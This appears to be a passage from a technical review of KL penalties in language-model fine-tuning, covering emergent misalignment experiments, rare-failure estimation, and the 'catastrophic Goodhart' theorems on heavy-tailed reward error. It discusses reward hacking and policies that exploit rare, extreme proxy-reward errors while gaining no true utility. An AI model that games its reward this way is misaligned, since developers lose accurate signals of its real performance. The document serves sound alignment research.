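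Sampling may account for some of the retention that people attribute to KL. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 safety-trained chat models with GRPO and argues that GRPO can reinforce only what a model already produces consistently for a given prompt. It contrasts this with an earlier method that sampled 160 conversations and trained on the best and worst sixteenth, so even one unlikely harmful strategy could enter the data. GRPO's sampling gives protection without a KL limit, but only against behaviors too rare to appear in a group of samples.

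### Experiments that vary the penalty

The most informative sweep of KL weights uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) studied a failure in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as subtly bad legal advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a KL penalty toward the original model, computed only on the fine-tuning data, and varied the penalty's weight. A language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain.

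| KL weight | Legal data: misaligned answers to general questions | Legal data: misaligned answers to legal questions | Medical data: misaligned answers to general questions | Medical data: misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
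| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0% | 0.8% |

These figures come from single runs, but they show a clear trend in the penalty's favor. A strong enough penalty protected the model's answers to the general questions even though those questions never entered the KL term. The penalty can therefore protect behavior on unseen prompts, although it doesn't guarantee that protection.

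A weak penalty did little on the legal data, though, and a strong one worked partly by stopping the model from learning what the data taught. That hardly matters when the data teaches bad advice, but with a weight of 0.1, the model also failed to learn arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. It scored 0% to 1% on the three versions with changed symbols, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty did no harm and may have helped slightly. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the misalignment spread after only a short period of training without the penalty.

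The weights in this table aren't comparable with $\beta$ in reinforcement learning, because they balance KL against a different loss. Kaczér and colleagues did run GRPO on school mathematics with a smaller model. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% with $\beta$ = 0.1 and to 78.3% with $\beta$ = 0.3. With $\beta$ = 1 it fell to 61.3%. They did not measure safety in those runs. The obvious next experiment would be to train on mathematics or code with several values of $\beta$ and measure refusals at each, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

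When the reward covers safety, a strong KL penalty can limit how much training improves it. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trained models to resist jailbreaks. The defense success rate was 98.3% with $\beta$ = 0.005 but 93.6% with $\beta$ = 0.01, because the stronger penalty also kept the policy closer to the reference model's mistakes.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a similar drawback in a small controlled study of reward hacking. In one setting, training had made hacks less common among the answers the checker accepted. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 undid this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's mixture of honest answers and hacks, which helps only when training would otherwise produce a worse mixture.

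Other studies test whether the measured divergence predicts damage, without changing the penalty. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained five models for safety, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics at a range of learning rates. They found that the safety reward fell as the divergence per token grew, and that larger models lost less. Most of the runs stayed below 0.3 nats per token, but over a 200-token reply that rate adds up to 60 nats, far beyond the point where any bound on failure applies. The divergence therefore served as a warning sign even at values too large to guarantee a limit on failures.

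Their remedy is to train the model, before anyone fine-tunes it, to maintain its reward even under the worst policy within a chosen KL distance. They report that this substantially reduces the later loss of safety. For a behavior that either fails or doesn't, the worst case at a fixed KL distance depends only on the starting failure rate $p$, so this training amounts to lowering $p$.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence on the new task reliably predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities, whichever training method produced it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the fit as $R^2$ = 0.96, a correlation of about 0.98. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models, methods and datasets, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less.

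According to *Retaining by Doing*, the divergence that predicts forgetting is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference model's outputs. The training penalty uses the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The two differ greatly when a policy drops a behavior. In the example where requests for confirmation fall from 5% to one in 10,000, the penalized divergence is 0.05 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is 0.26. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions during reinforcement learning and found that raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the penalized divergence, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ fell much more slowly. The penalized divergence can therefore be small even when the policy has lost much of what the reference model used to do.

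### Checking the behavior directly

The simplest improvement is to report KL separately for safety prompts, as a total per reply. This removes the dilution, so the cap on the failure rate applies directly to those prompts. But it can cause false alarms, because changes in the wording of a long refusal may add several nats. Safety prompts are also a mixture, so their average KL can still mask a large change on a rare kind of request.

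The strength of the KL limit can also vary by prompt type. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies its KL term only to benign prompts, which leaves the model free to change its answers to harmful prompts. Together with one other change, this cut needless refusals by Qwen3-8B from 14.4% to 1.2% and raised reasoning accuracy from 78.9% to 80.6%. This suits a run meant to improve safety, but in a run on mathematics the tighter constraint would belong on the safety prompts.

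Such a constraint requires safety prompts in the training mix. Their presence alone strengthens the guarantee only a little. If they make up 10% of the prompts, an average limit of 0.1 nats still allows 1 nat on each, enough to raise a failure rate from 0.1% to 22%. The larger benefit is that the objective can now score the behavior. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), for example, switches off the KL term and uses a safety classifier for reward, alongside exact answer checks for mathematics.

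Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results from mixing in other data. They added 5% ordinary questions and answers, excluding refusals, and chose answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. On the legal data, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 25.3% to 0.8%. The model still learned the bad legal advice almost as well as before, whereas the KL penalty at 0.1 prevented more than half of that learning. The added data worked less well on the 32B model, where the rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.8% to 4.0%. Adding data also left more incoherent answers than the KL penalty did.

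Finally, developers can sample the trained policy on safety prompts and count failures. If 3,000 replies contain none, the failure rate on that kind of prompt is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, while a limit of 0.1 nats would guarantee only that it is at most 3.7%. Unlike this test, the KL bound covers every kind of failure at once, including those nobody thought to look for.

Sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures, because ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million replies without a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two alternatives on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, draws them more often than they would normally occur, and gives each one less weight to correct for this. An input drawn a thousand times more often than normal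 counts as a thousandth of a hit. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and computes how much of it falls in the region that would produce the output. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat plain sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends this work to probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using a new method that operates on the model's internal activations. In both studies, the event is that a particular token is the model's most likely next token, over inputs from a precisely specified distribution. Helping with an attack is harder to define because it takes many forms, and nobody can write down the distribution of requests that a deployed model will receive.

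*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) comes closer to that situation. For each query in a modest test set, it computes the probability that the model gives a specific harmful output, often using telltale keywords. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the far larger number of queries expected in deployment. The method predicted how often risky queries would appear even when the test set contained none. The choice of curve for the extrapolation matters, since a log-normal fit slightly underestimated the extremes and so badly underestimated how common risky queries were. The forecast also assumes that deployment brings the same kinds of queries as the test set.

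## Why heavy-tailed reward error defeats a KL penalty

Outputs too rare to appear in thousands of samples can still dominate a policy's average reward if their reward is extreme enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero and almost no gain in true utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

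The result grew out of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. In the first, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa modeled optimization as selecting outputs with a high proxy reward, and assumed that the reward error was independent of true utility. A later post studied the KL-penalized objective and dropped that assumption from the main result. Kwa and colleagues presented the combined work at NeurIPS 2024. When a reader of the first post objected that ending up no better than the starting point is hardly a catastrophe, the reply was that the name echoes catastrophic forgetting, and that alignment training that adds nothing to the base model is bad for its developer.

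### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a reward $U$ is the probability that it exceeds a high value $x$ when the reference model writes the output. The reward is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,P_0(U > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a > 0.$$

A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, because for every $a > 0$ the factor $e^{ax}$ eventually grows faster than the tail shrinks. Light tails fall at least exponentially fast. Normal, exponential and bounded quantities are light-tailed, while lognormal quantities, power laws and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

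Guaranteeing a reward above $x$ requires at least $-\ln P_0(U > x)$ nats of KL divergence, the same formula as for any other event. The table gives this minimum for four distributions.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding $x$ | $x$ = 10 | $x$ = 100 | $x$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | About $e^{-x^2/2}$ | 53 | 5,006 | 500,008 |
| Exponential | $e^{-x}$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
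| Stretched exponential | $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Power law | $x^{-3}$ | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

The KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the reward for the two light-tailed distributions, but more slowly for the two heavy-tailed ones, so their divergence per unit of reward falls toward zero. At $x$ = 1,000, the divergence is one nat per unit of reward for the exponential and 0.02 for the power law.

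*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks tails on a scale by a parameter $\theta$, where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls roughly like $e^{-x^\theta}$. Normal tails have $\theta = 2$, exponential tails have $\theta = 1$, and tails with $\theta$ below 1 are heavy. The stretched exponential in the table has $\theta = 1/2$. A power law has a heavier tail than any distribution on this scale.

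### A large gain for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is another distribution whose mean is above $M$ and whose KL divergence from the original is below $\epsilon$.

The proof constructs such a distribution by choosing a constant $c$ and a high threshold $t$, then raising the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$ while keeping relative probabilities on each side of the threshold the same. Rewards above $t$ now occur with probability $c/t$ and average more than $t$, so they contribute more than $c$ to the mean. The extra probability comes from rewards at or below $t$, and for large $t$ the resulting drop in their contribution to the mean is negligible.

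The divergence follows from the two-outcome formula, with "the reward exceeds $t$" as the event:

$$\mathrm{KL} = d\big(c/t \,\|\, P_0(U>t)\big) \le c\cdot\frac{-\ln P_0(U>t)}{t}.$$

The fraction on the right is the divergence per unit of reward from the previous table. For a heavy tail, it goes to zero as $t$ grows, and the KL divergence goes to zero with it.

For example, suppose the original rewards follow the power law $P_0(U>t) = t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, which has a mean of 1.5. Rewards above $t$ then average $1.5t$. With $c = 10$, the new distribution gives them probability $c/t = 10/t$, so they contribute 15 to the new mean at every threshold $t \ge 10$.

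| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability of exceeding $t$ | Policy's probability | Contribution to the mean | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

Raising the threshold from a thousand to a million leaves the gain unchanged, because the extreme rewards are a thousand times larger but occur a thousand times less often. The divergence falls about 500-fold rather than a thousandfold, because the logarithm of their rarity doubles.

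A larger $c$ gives a larger gain. If the policy raises the tail probability to $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead of $10/t$, the mean can grow while the divergence shrinks as the threshold $t$ rises. At a threshold of a million, the tail contributes 1,500 to the mean and the divergence is 0.034 nats. At a trillion, the tail contributes 1.5 million and the divergence is 0.00007 nats.

The same construction with $c = 10$ fails for light tails. In each row below, the rewards above the threshold contribute at least 10 to the mean.

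| Distribution | KL divergence at $t$ = 1,000 | KL divergence at $t$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Exponential | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Stretched exponential | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Power law | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

Zhang and colleagues show the same weakness with a different construction. A selector picks the highest of $n$ independent rewards with probability $c/\ln n$, and otherwise picks one at random. They use mutual information to measure how much the choice depends on the rewards. This is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the choice and the rewards and the distribution they would have if independent. As $n$ grows, the mutual information stays bounded while the average selected reward goes to infinity. With the stretched exponential and $c = 1$, the mean reward without selection is 2. Choosing among a million rewards raises the mean to 17 with 0.74 nats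 of mutual information, and choosing among a trillion raises it to 31 with 0.84 nats.

### From rewards to a language model

Theorem 1 is about a distribution over numbers, but a policy chooses tokens. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the result to policies under two conditions. First, each token must lead to exactly one next state, which holds when the state is the text so far. Second, the reward must depend only on the finished text.

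The construction splits outputs into two groups by whether their reward exceeds $t$, and changes the probability of each group with the lowest possible KL divergence. Its divergence over whole outputs therefore equals the divergence over rewards in Theorem 1. The total over the output is below $\epsilon$, so the average per token is too.

At a threshold of a million in the power-law example, the density ratio is 0.99999 for ordinary outputs and ten trillion for extreme ones. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, which is only about 30 for the extreme outputs, and only one in 100,000 outputs in that average is extreme. Higher-order Rényi divergences give more weight to such large ratios.

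Sampling would seldom expose this policy, because a batch of 1,024 outputs has only about a 1% chance of containing an extreme one.

The first condition excludes some agent training. When a user or tool responds unpredictably, the policy does not control those responses, so it cannot freely reweight whole conversations. Theorem 3 therefore covers a single reply to a fixed prompt but not every multi-step task.

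### What happens to true utility

A small divergence leaves room for a huge proxy reward, but not for a large improvement in a light-tailed true utility. Theorem 2 establishes this limit. It also follows from the formula for the training objective, which equals $\beta \ln Z$ minus a penalty that is never negative. Putting $V$ in place of $U$ gives, for any policy and any $\beta > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big].$$

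If $V$ is light-tailed, the last term is finite once $\beta$ is large enough, so bounding the KL divergence also bounds utility. As the KL divergence goes to zero, this bound approaches the reference model's average utility. If $V$ is heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite for every $\beta$, and the inequality gives no bound.

If $V$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best choice of $\beta$ gives an upper bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the gain. The policy in the bottom row of the power-law table gains 15 in proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. At that KL divergence, true utility can rise by at most 0.024 if it is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

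Kwa and colleagues show in Corollary 1 that when utility is light-tailed and the reward error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity as their KL divergence from the reference model goes to zero, while their utility approaches a level no higher than the reference model's. The result holds however the error and the utility are related. Utility barely changes because almost all the policy's outputs are ones the reference model might have produced.

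Utility could also fall below the reference model's. The same inequality applied to $-V$ limits the loss if very bad outcomes are light-tailed. But if they are heavy-tailed, as they might be in a task where rare mistakes can cause enormous losses, Theorem 1 applies to $-V$, and a policy with a tiny divergence can have an arbitrarily low average utility.

### An objective without an optimum

If the proxy reward $U$ is heavy-tailed, the penalized objective $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ has no maximum, however large $\beta$ is.

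Suppose a developer sets $\beta$ to 1,000,000. In the power-law example, a threshold of a million gives a penalty of 289, far more than the gain of 15. At a threshold of a billion, the penalty falls to 0.43 and the gain is still 15. Raising $c$ and then $t$ makes the objective exceed any chosen value.

The formula for the optimal policy fails for the same reason. With a heavy tail, $e^{U/\beta}$ grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the constant $Z$ is infinite. KL-regularized training also can't be interpreted as Bayesian updating in this case, because the posterior does not exist.

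Exponential tails are a borderline case. If $P_0(U > x) = e^{-x}$, the optimum exists only when $\beta > 1$. With normal tails, it exists for every positive $\beta$.

### How light-tailed error differs

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal under the reference model, each with a standard deviation of 1. The factor $e^{U/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Each of these shifts the mean of its own variable by $1/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is $1/\beta^2$, so a policy that diverges by $K$ nats gains $2\sqrt{K}$ in proxy reward, of which $\sqrt{K}$ is true utility.

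Here half of every gain is real, but large gains require a large divergence. Raising the proxy by 15 of its own standard deviations takes 112.5 nats. The power law has a standard deviation of 0.87, so its 15-point gain at 0.0003 nats is about 17 standard deviations. Finite variance, which the power law has, evidently does not prevent the problem.

Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if the reward's tails under the reference model fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's, no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Here $\sigma$ describes the width of those tails. This limit helps to explain why Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. Mroueh attributes the limit to the reward's tails, so a better training algorithm cannot raise it. For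 a reward of 0 or 1, $\sigma$ is at most one half and the limit becomes $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is Pinsker's bound.

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues generalizes the favorable case. If $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and $U$ has a continuous distribution, the optimal policy's true utility goes to infinity as $\beta$ goes to zero. The theorem as printed does not require $V$ and $X$ to be independent, but the paper's discussion lists independence among its assumptions.

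The proof is short because the error and the utility $V$ are independent. The weight $e^{U/\beta}$ splits into a factor for each, so the optimal policy changes the distribution of $V$ exactly as it would if the reward were $V$ alone. Lowering $\beta$ therefore puts more weight on high utility. The error adds only to the proxy reward and the divergence. For the optimum to exist at each $\beta$ on the way to zero, the tails must also fall faster than every exponential. The exponential distribution fails this condition, although it counts as light-tailed.

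### Selecting outputs with a high reward

Theorems 5 and 6 use the model from the first forum post, where optimization means keeping only outputs with $U \ge t$ and raising $t$. Both require $V$ and $X$ to be independent.

The divergence from this kind of selection grows with the threshold $t$, and under the power law it reaches 20.7 nats at $t = 1{,}000$. The two theorems therefore show that, when error is heavy-tailed, a large divergence can also bring little gain in true utility.

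When the total $X + V$ has to exceed a threshold, an output with higher utility $V$ can do so with a smaller error $X$. How much this helps depends on the error's tail. Suppose the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 10. An output with $V = 3$ needs an error above 7, which is 170 billion times more likely than an error above 10, so selection strongly favors useful outputs. With the power law and a threshold of 1,000, an output with $V = 3$ needs an error above 997, which is only 0.9% more likely than an error above 1,000, so utility has almost no effect on which outputs are selected.

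Theorem 5, which covers heavy tails, requires $V$ to have a finite mean and $X$ to be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If $X$ is subexponential, the sum of two independent copies of $X$ exceeds a very high value about twice as often as one copy does, because a huge sum nearly always comes from one huge term. The tail of $V$ must also be lighter than that of $X$ by a factor of more than $t$. Under these conditions, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to its ordinary level as $t$ grows.

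The proof divides the possible values of $V$ using a margin $h$ that grows slowly with $t$.

1. When $V$ is below $-h$, the output is already unusual, and it needs an even larger error to reach the threshold.
2. When $V$ is between $-h$ and $h$, the tail of $X$ is so flat that selection barely changes the distribution of $V$.
3. When $V$ is between $h$ and $t-h$, both terms have to be fairly large, which is much rarer than one extreme error.
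4. When $V$ is above $t-h$, utility nearly reaches the threshold by itself. Its lighter tail makes this much rarer than an extreme error.

Only the second range has a noticeable effect on the average, and there $V$ keeps its ordinary distribution.

Theorem 6 covers errors for which $P_0(X>t+1)$ becomes negligible compared with $P_0(X>t)$. If $V$ has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average utility of the selected outputs goes to infinity, even when $V$ is heavy-tailed. Neither theorem covers exponential error. With an exponential $X$ of mean 1 and a standard normal $V$, selection raises average utility from 0 to a limit of 1.

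Kwa and colleagues simulated these cases with best-of-$n$ sampling, for $n$ up to 65,536 and with 100 trials at each setting. They gave utility a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, so that utility would account for most of the variation in ordinary outputs. With normal error, utility kept rising with $n$. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student $t$ error, both heavy-tailed, utility rose at first and began to decline at an $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, utility never rose significantly.

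The theorems describe a limit, so moderate optimization of a proxy with heavy-tailed error can still improve true utility at first. But a developer who sees only the proxy won't know when the improvement ends.

### When error depends on utility

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the favorable results. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argued that a proxy typically fails because it stops tracking utility in unfamiliar situations. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Similarly, a research proposal could get a high rating by being persuasive enough to manipulate its judge, and the resulting error would not resemble random noise.

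Even an error that looks harmless can cause trouble. In the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility $V$ is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of utility, its errors are light-tailed, and it is exact for the best outputs.

Selecting for a high proxy reward nevertheless favors mediocre outputs, because only they can have a large error. The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it should be 1, because selection also pushes $V$ to the top of the range where errors occur. The counterexample still works, since average utility stays bounded while the proxy reward grows without bound.

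KL-regularized training has the same problem. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy has an average proxy reward of about 41, of which utility contributes 0.9. If the error were independent of $V$, with a standard deviation of 2, utility would contribute 10. Removing errors from the best outputs therefore makes the result much worse. When the error is independent, the best outputs are also greatly overestimated at times, so they can compete with overrated mediocre ones. One of the first post's writers took this as a sign that success with light-tailed error is fragile.

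Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, work out two other kinds of dependence, again by selecting for a high proxy. In the first, utility and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $k$. Average utility among outputs scoring above $t$ then grows like

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+2k}\,t.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that utility varies more than the error, which makes this coefficient positive, so utility grows without limit whatever the covariance. Without that assumption, the coefficient can be negative. For example, if $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $k = -1.5$, utility falls by 0.25 points for each one-point increase in the threshold. Strong optimization can therefore steadily reduce utility even when both variables are light-tailed.

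In their second case, utility has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The error follows a power law, and outputs with little utility tend to have larger errors. Selecting for high proxy scores now drives utility to zero, its minimum, instead of back to its ordinary level. With the $x^{-3}$ error tail used above, outputs scoring above 1,000 have an average utility of about one billionth. A lighter power-law tail makes utility fall faster in this example, because the link between error and utility then pairs each large error with an even lower utility.

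Gao and colleagues saw true performance decline under optimization, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues explain this by dependence between error and true reward, since the features that produce a large error may themselves be undesirable. They also consider it possible that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails. Light tails alone therefore do not show that a proxy is safe to optimize.

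### From existence to training

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one of many families that score well. They think optimizing the penalized objective would more likely make both the proxy reward and the divergence grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too.

They expect more trouble when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust $\beta$ to keep the divergence near a target. They consider a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how extreme those errors are. In the following numerical example, the KL limit is 1 nat, $V$ is standard normal, and $X$ independently follows the $x^{-3}$ power law.

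| Use of the 1 nat | Gain in true utility | Gain from reward error |
|---|---|---|
| All on higher utility | 1.41 | 0 |
| Half on utility, half on errors above 1,000,000 | 1.00 | About 20,700 |
| All on errors above 1,000,000 | 0 | About 40,700 |

Giving up the last point of utility adds about 20,000 to the proxy reward, so an ideal optimizer would use almost all of the allowed KL divergence to exploit errors. If the errors were more extreme, giving up that point would add even more.

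An objective that caps the credit for average proxy reward also leads to a bad result. A policy can reach the cap with almost no KL divergence by getting rare, extreme rewards. The best remaining way to improve the objective is then to reduce the divergence further, which by Theorem 2 returns true utility to the reference level.

Training must sample extreme outputs before it can reinforce them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run sampled about 5.3 million outputs. If that many came from a reference model whose rewards followed the $x^{-3}$ power law, the highest reward would typically be around 200. Raising the average reward by 15 using outputs with rewards above 200 takes about 0.6 nats. That is far less than light tails would require, but far more than the 0.0003 nats needed using outputs with rewards above a million. An output with a reward that high would appear about once in $10^{18}$ samples.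 Training could reach such outputs only if reinforcing one output made more extreme ones likelier, for instance because the reward rises steadily with some feature of the text.

GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group can also limit the effect of extreme rewards. If one answer in a group of 16 has an extreme reward and the other 15 rewards are equal, the extreme reward is about 3.9 standard deviations above the group average, whether it is 200 or a million. A method that rescales rewards this way does not maximize the average proxy reward that the theorems describe.

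Best-of-$n$ sampling is also limited, because it cannot make any output more than $n$ times as likely. With the power law, choosing the best of 1,000 outputs raises the average reward from 1.5 to about 13.5, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that for tails on their $\theta$ scale, the gain grows at most like $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$, and conclude that best-of-$n$ avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. The true utility of the chosen outputs can still decline, as the simulations showed.

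A language model with a limited output length has a finite number of possible outputs, so its reward is bounded and, strictly speaking, light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

Capping the error restores an optimal policy, but that policy may not be a good one. Suppose that $X$ follows the power law up to 1,000 and that $V$ is independent and standard normal. Raising the average error by 15 now requires a divergence of at least about a quarter of a nat. As $\beta$ falls, the optimal policy changes abruptly. It produces errors near the ceiling 0.4% of the time at $\beta = 60$, 8% at $\beta = 50$ and 91% at $\beta = 40$. At $\beta = 40$, the divergence is about 19 nats and the average error is above 850, but true utility has risen by only 0.025.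 Optimizing utility alone with the same divergence would have raised it by about 6.

At much lower $\beta$, utility rises in this example because the error has reached its cap and further optimization can't increase it. Theorem 4 applies to the capped error, and utility does grow without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. But raising utility by 10 would take $\beta = 0.1$ and 50 nats beyond those already used to increase the error. At intermediate divergences, the capped reward behaves much like a heavy-tailed one. How closely real rewards resemble this example is an empirical question, and the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked mostly light-tailed.

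## Whether real reward signals are heavy-tailed and whether training exploits them

The open reward models that researchers have measured appear to give light-tailed scores on ordinary text. But these measurements don't show how high the scores go on other text, and optimization can reduce true performance even when the tails are light. Whether rare outputs matter in practice depends on the kind of reward and on whether training ever samples them.

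### Tail measurements

For their 2024 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 7B-chat wrote, each starting from five random tokens.

They checked the scores for heavy tails with several diagnostics. A normal probability plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal data form a straight line, and heavier tails bend away from it. An exponential plot makes the same comparison between the upper half of the scores and an exponential distribution. The Hill estimator divides each of the largest scores by the smallest of them and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law $x^{-a}$, the estimate settles near $1/a$, while for lighter tails it keeps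 drifting as the number of top scores included changes.

Pythia's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's text, for which the Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, one outlier on the exponential plot, and a Hill estimate of about 0.20 over part of the range. An estimate of 0.20 corresponds to a tail of $x^{-5}$, but it does not by itself establish a heavy tail, because the estimator gives a positive number for any sample of positive values and would give about 0.13 for the top 1% of draws from a standard normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic reference model than a source of random tokens.

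*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that this work did not fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether the fit stays stable as the threshold changes. The usual model is the generalized Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter $\xi$ is positive for power laws, zero for exponential tails and negative for bounded ones. With $n$ scores above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$. The top 1% of 16,000 texts is 160 scores, which gives a standard error of 0.08 when $\xi = 0$, so an estimate of exactly zero would still be compatible with a power law of roughly $x^{-6.5}$. Even knowing for certain that $\xi = 0$ wouldn't rule out catastrophic Goodhart, since lognormal and stretched exponential tails also have $\xi = 0$ and are heavy enough for it.

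The measurements also cover the proxy reward, not its error. A light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error, though a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed utility could cancel, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely. They pooled texts with different openings, whereas a policy optimizes its replies to each prompt separately, so a heavy tail on one prompt could go unnoticed.

Later measurements, though limited, agree with theirs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much stronger reward model, to score a small Llama model's partial and complete solutions to competition mathematics problems. In nine further sets of scores, the distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of each. Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose theory concerns heavy tails, also describe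 open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to make the tails heavy artificially for their main experiments.

The outputs that matter in the theorems have reference probabilities of one in a million or far less, so they lie much further into the tail than the top 20%. We can learn about them from a sample of 16,000 only by extrapolation.

### Scores that sampling does not find

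Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences with a high reward from Starling. The best had a reward of 2.24, while Llama's own text averaged −0.33. Producing this sequence in 1% of outputs would take the 13.35 nats of divergence computed earlier and raise the average reward by 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could instead sample only from the top 1/630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs, ranked by reward, which would raise the average far more.

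A short calculation shows how extreme a string's score would have to be for KL-regularized training to favor it. Let the string have reference probability $e^{-L}$ and a reward $r$ above the average, and let ordinary rewards be normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimal policy gives the string a weight of $e^{r/\beta - L}$ and all ordinary outputs together a weight of $e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$. The string outweighs them at some value of $\beta$ only if

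$$r > \sigma\sqrt{2L}.$$

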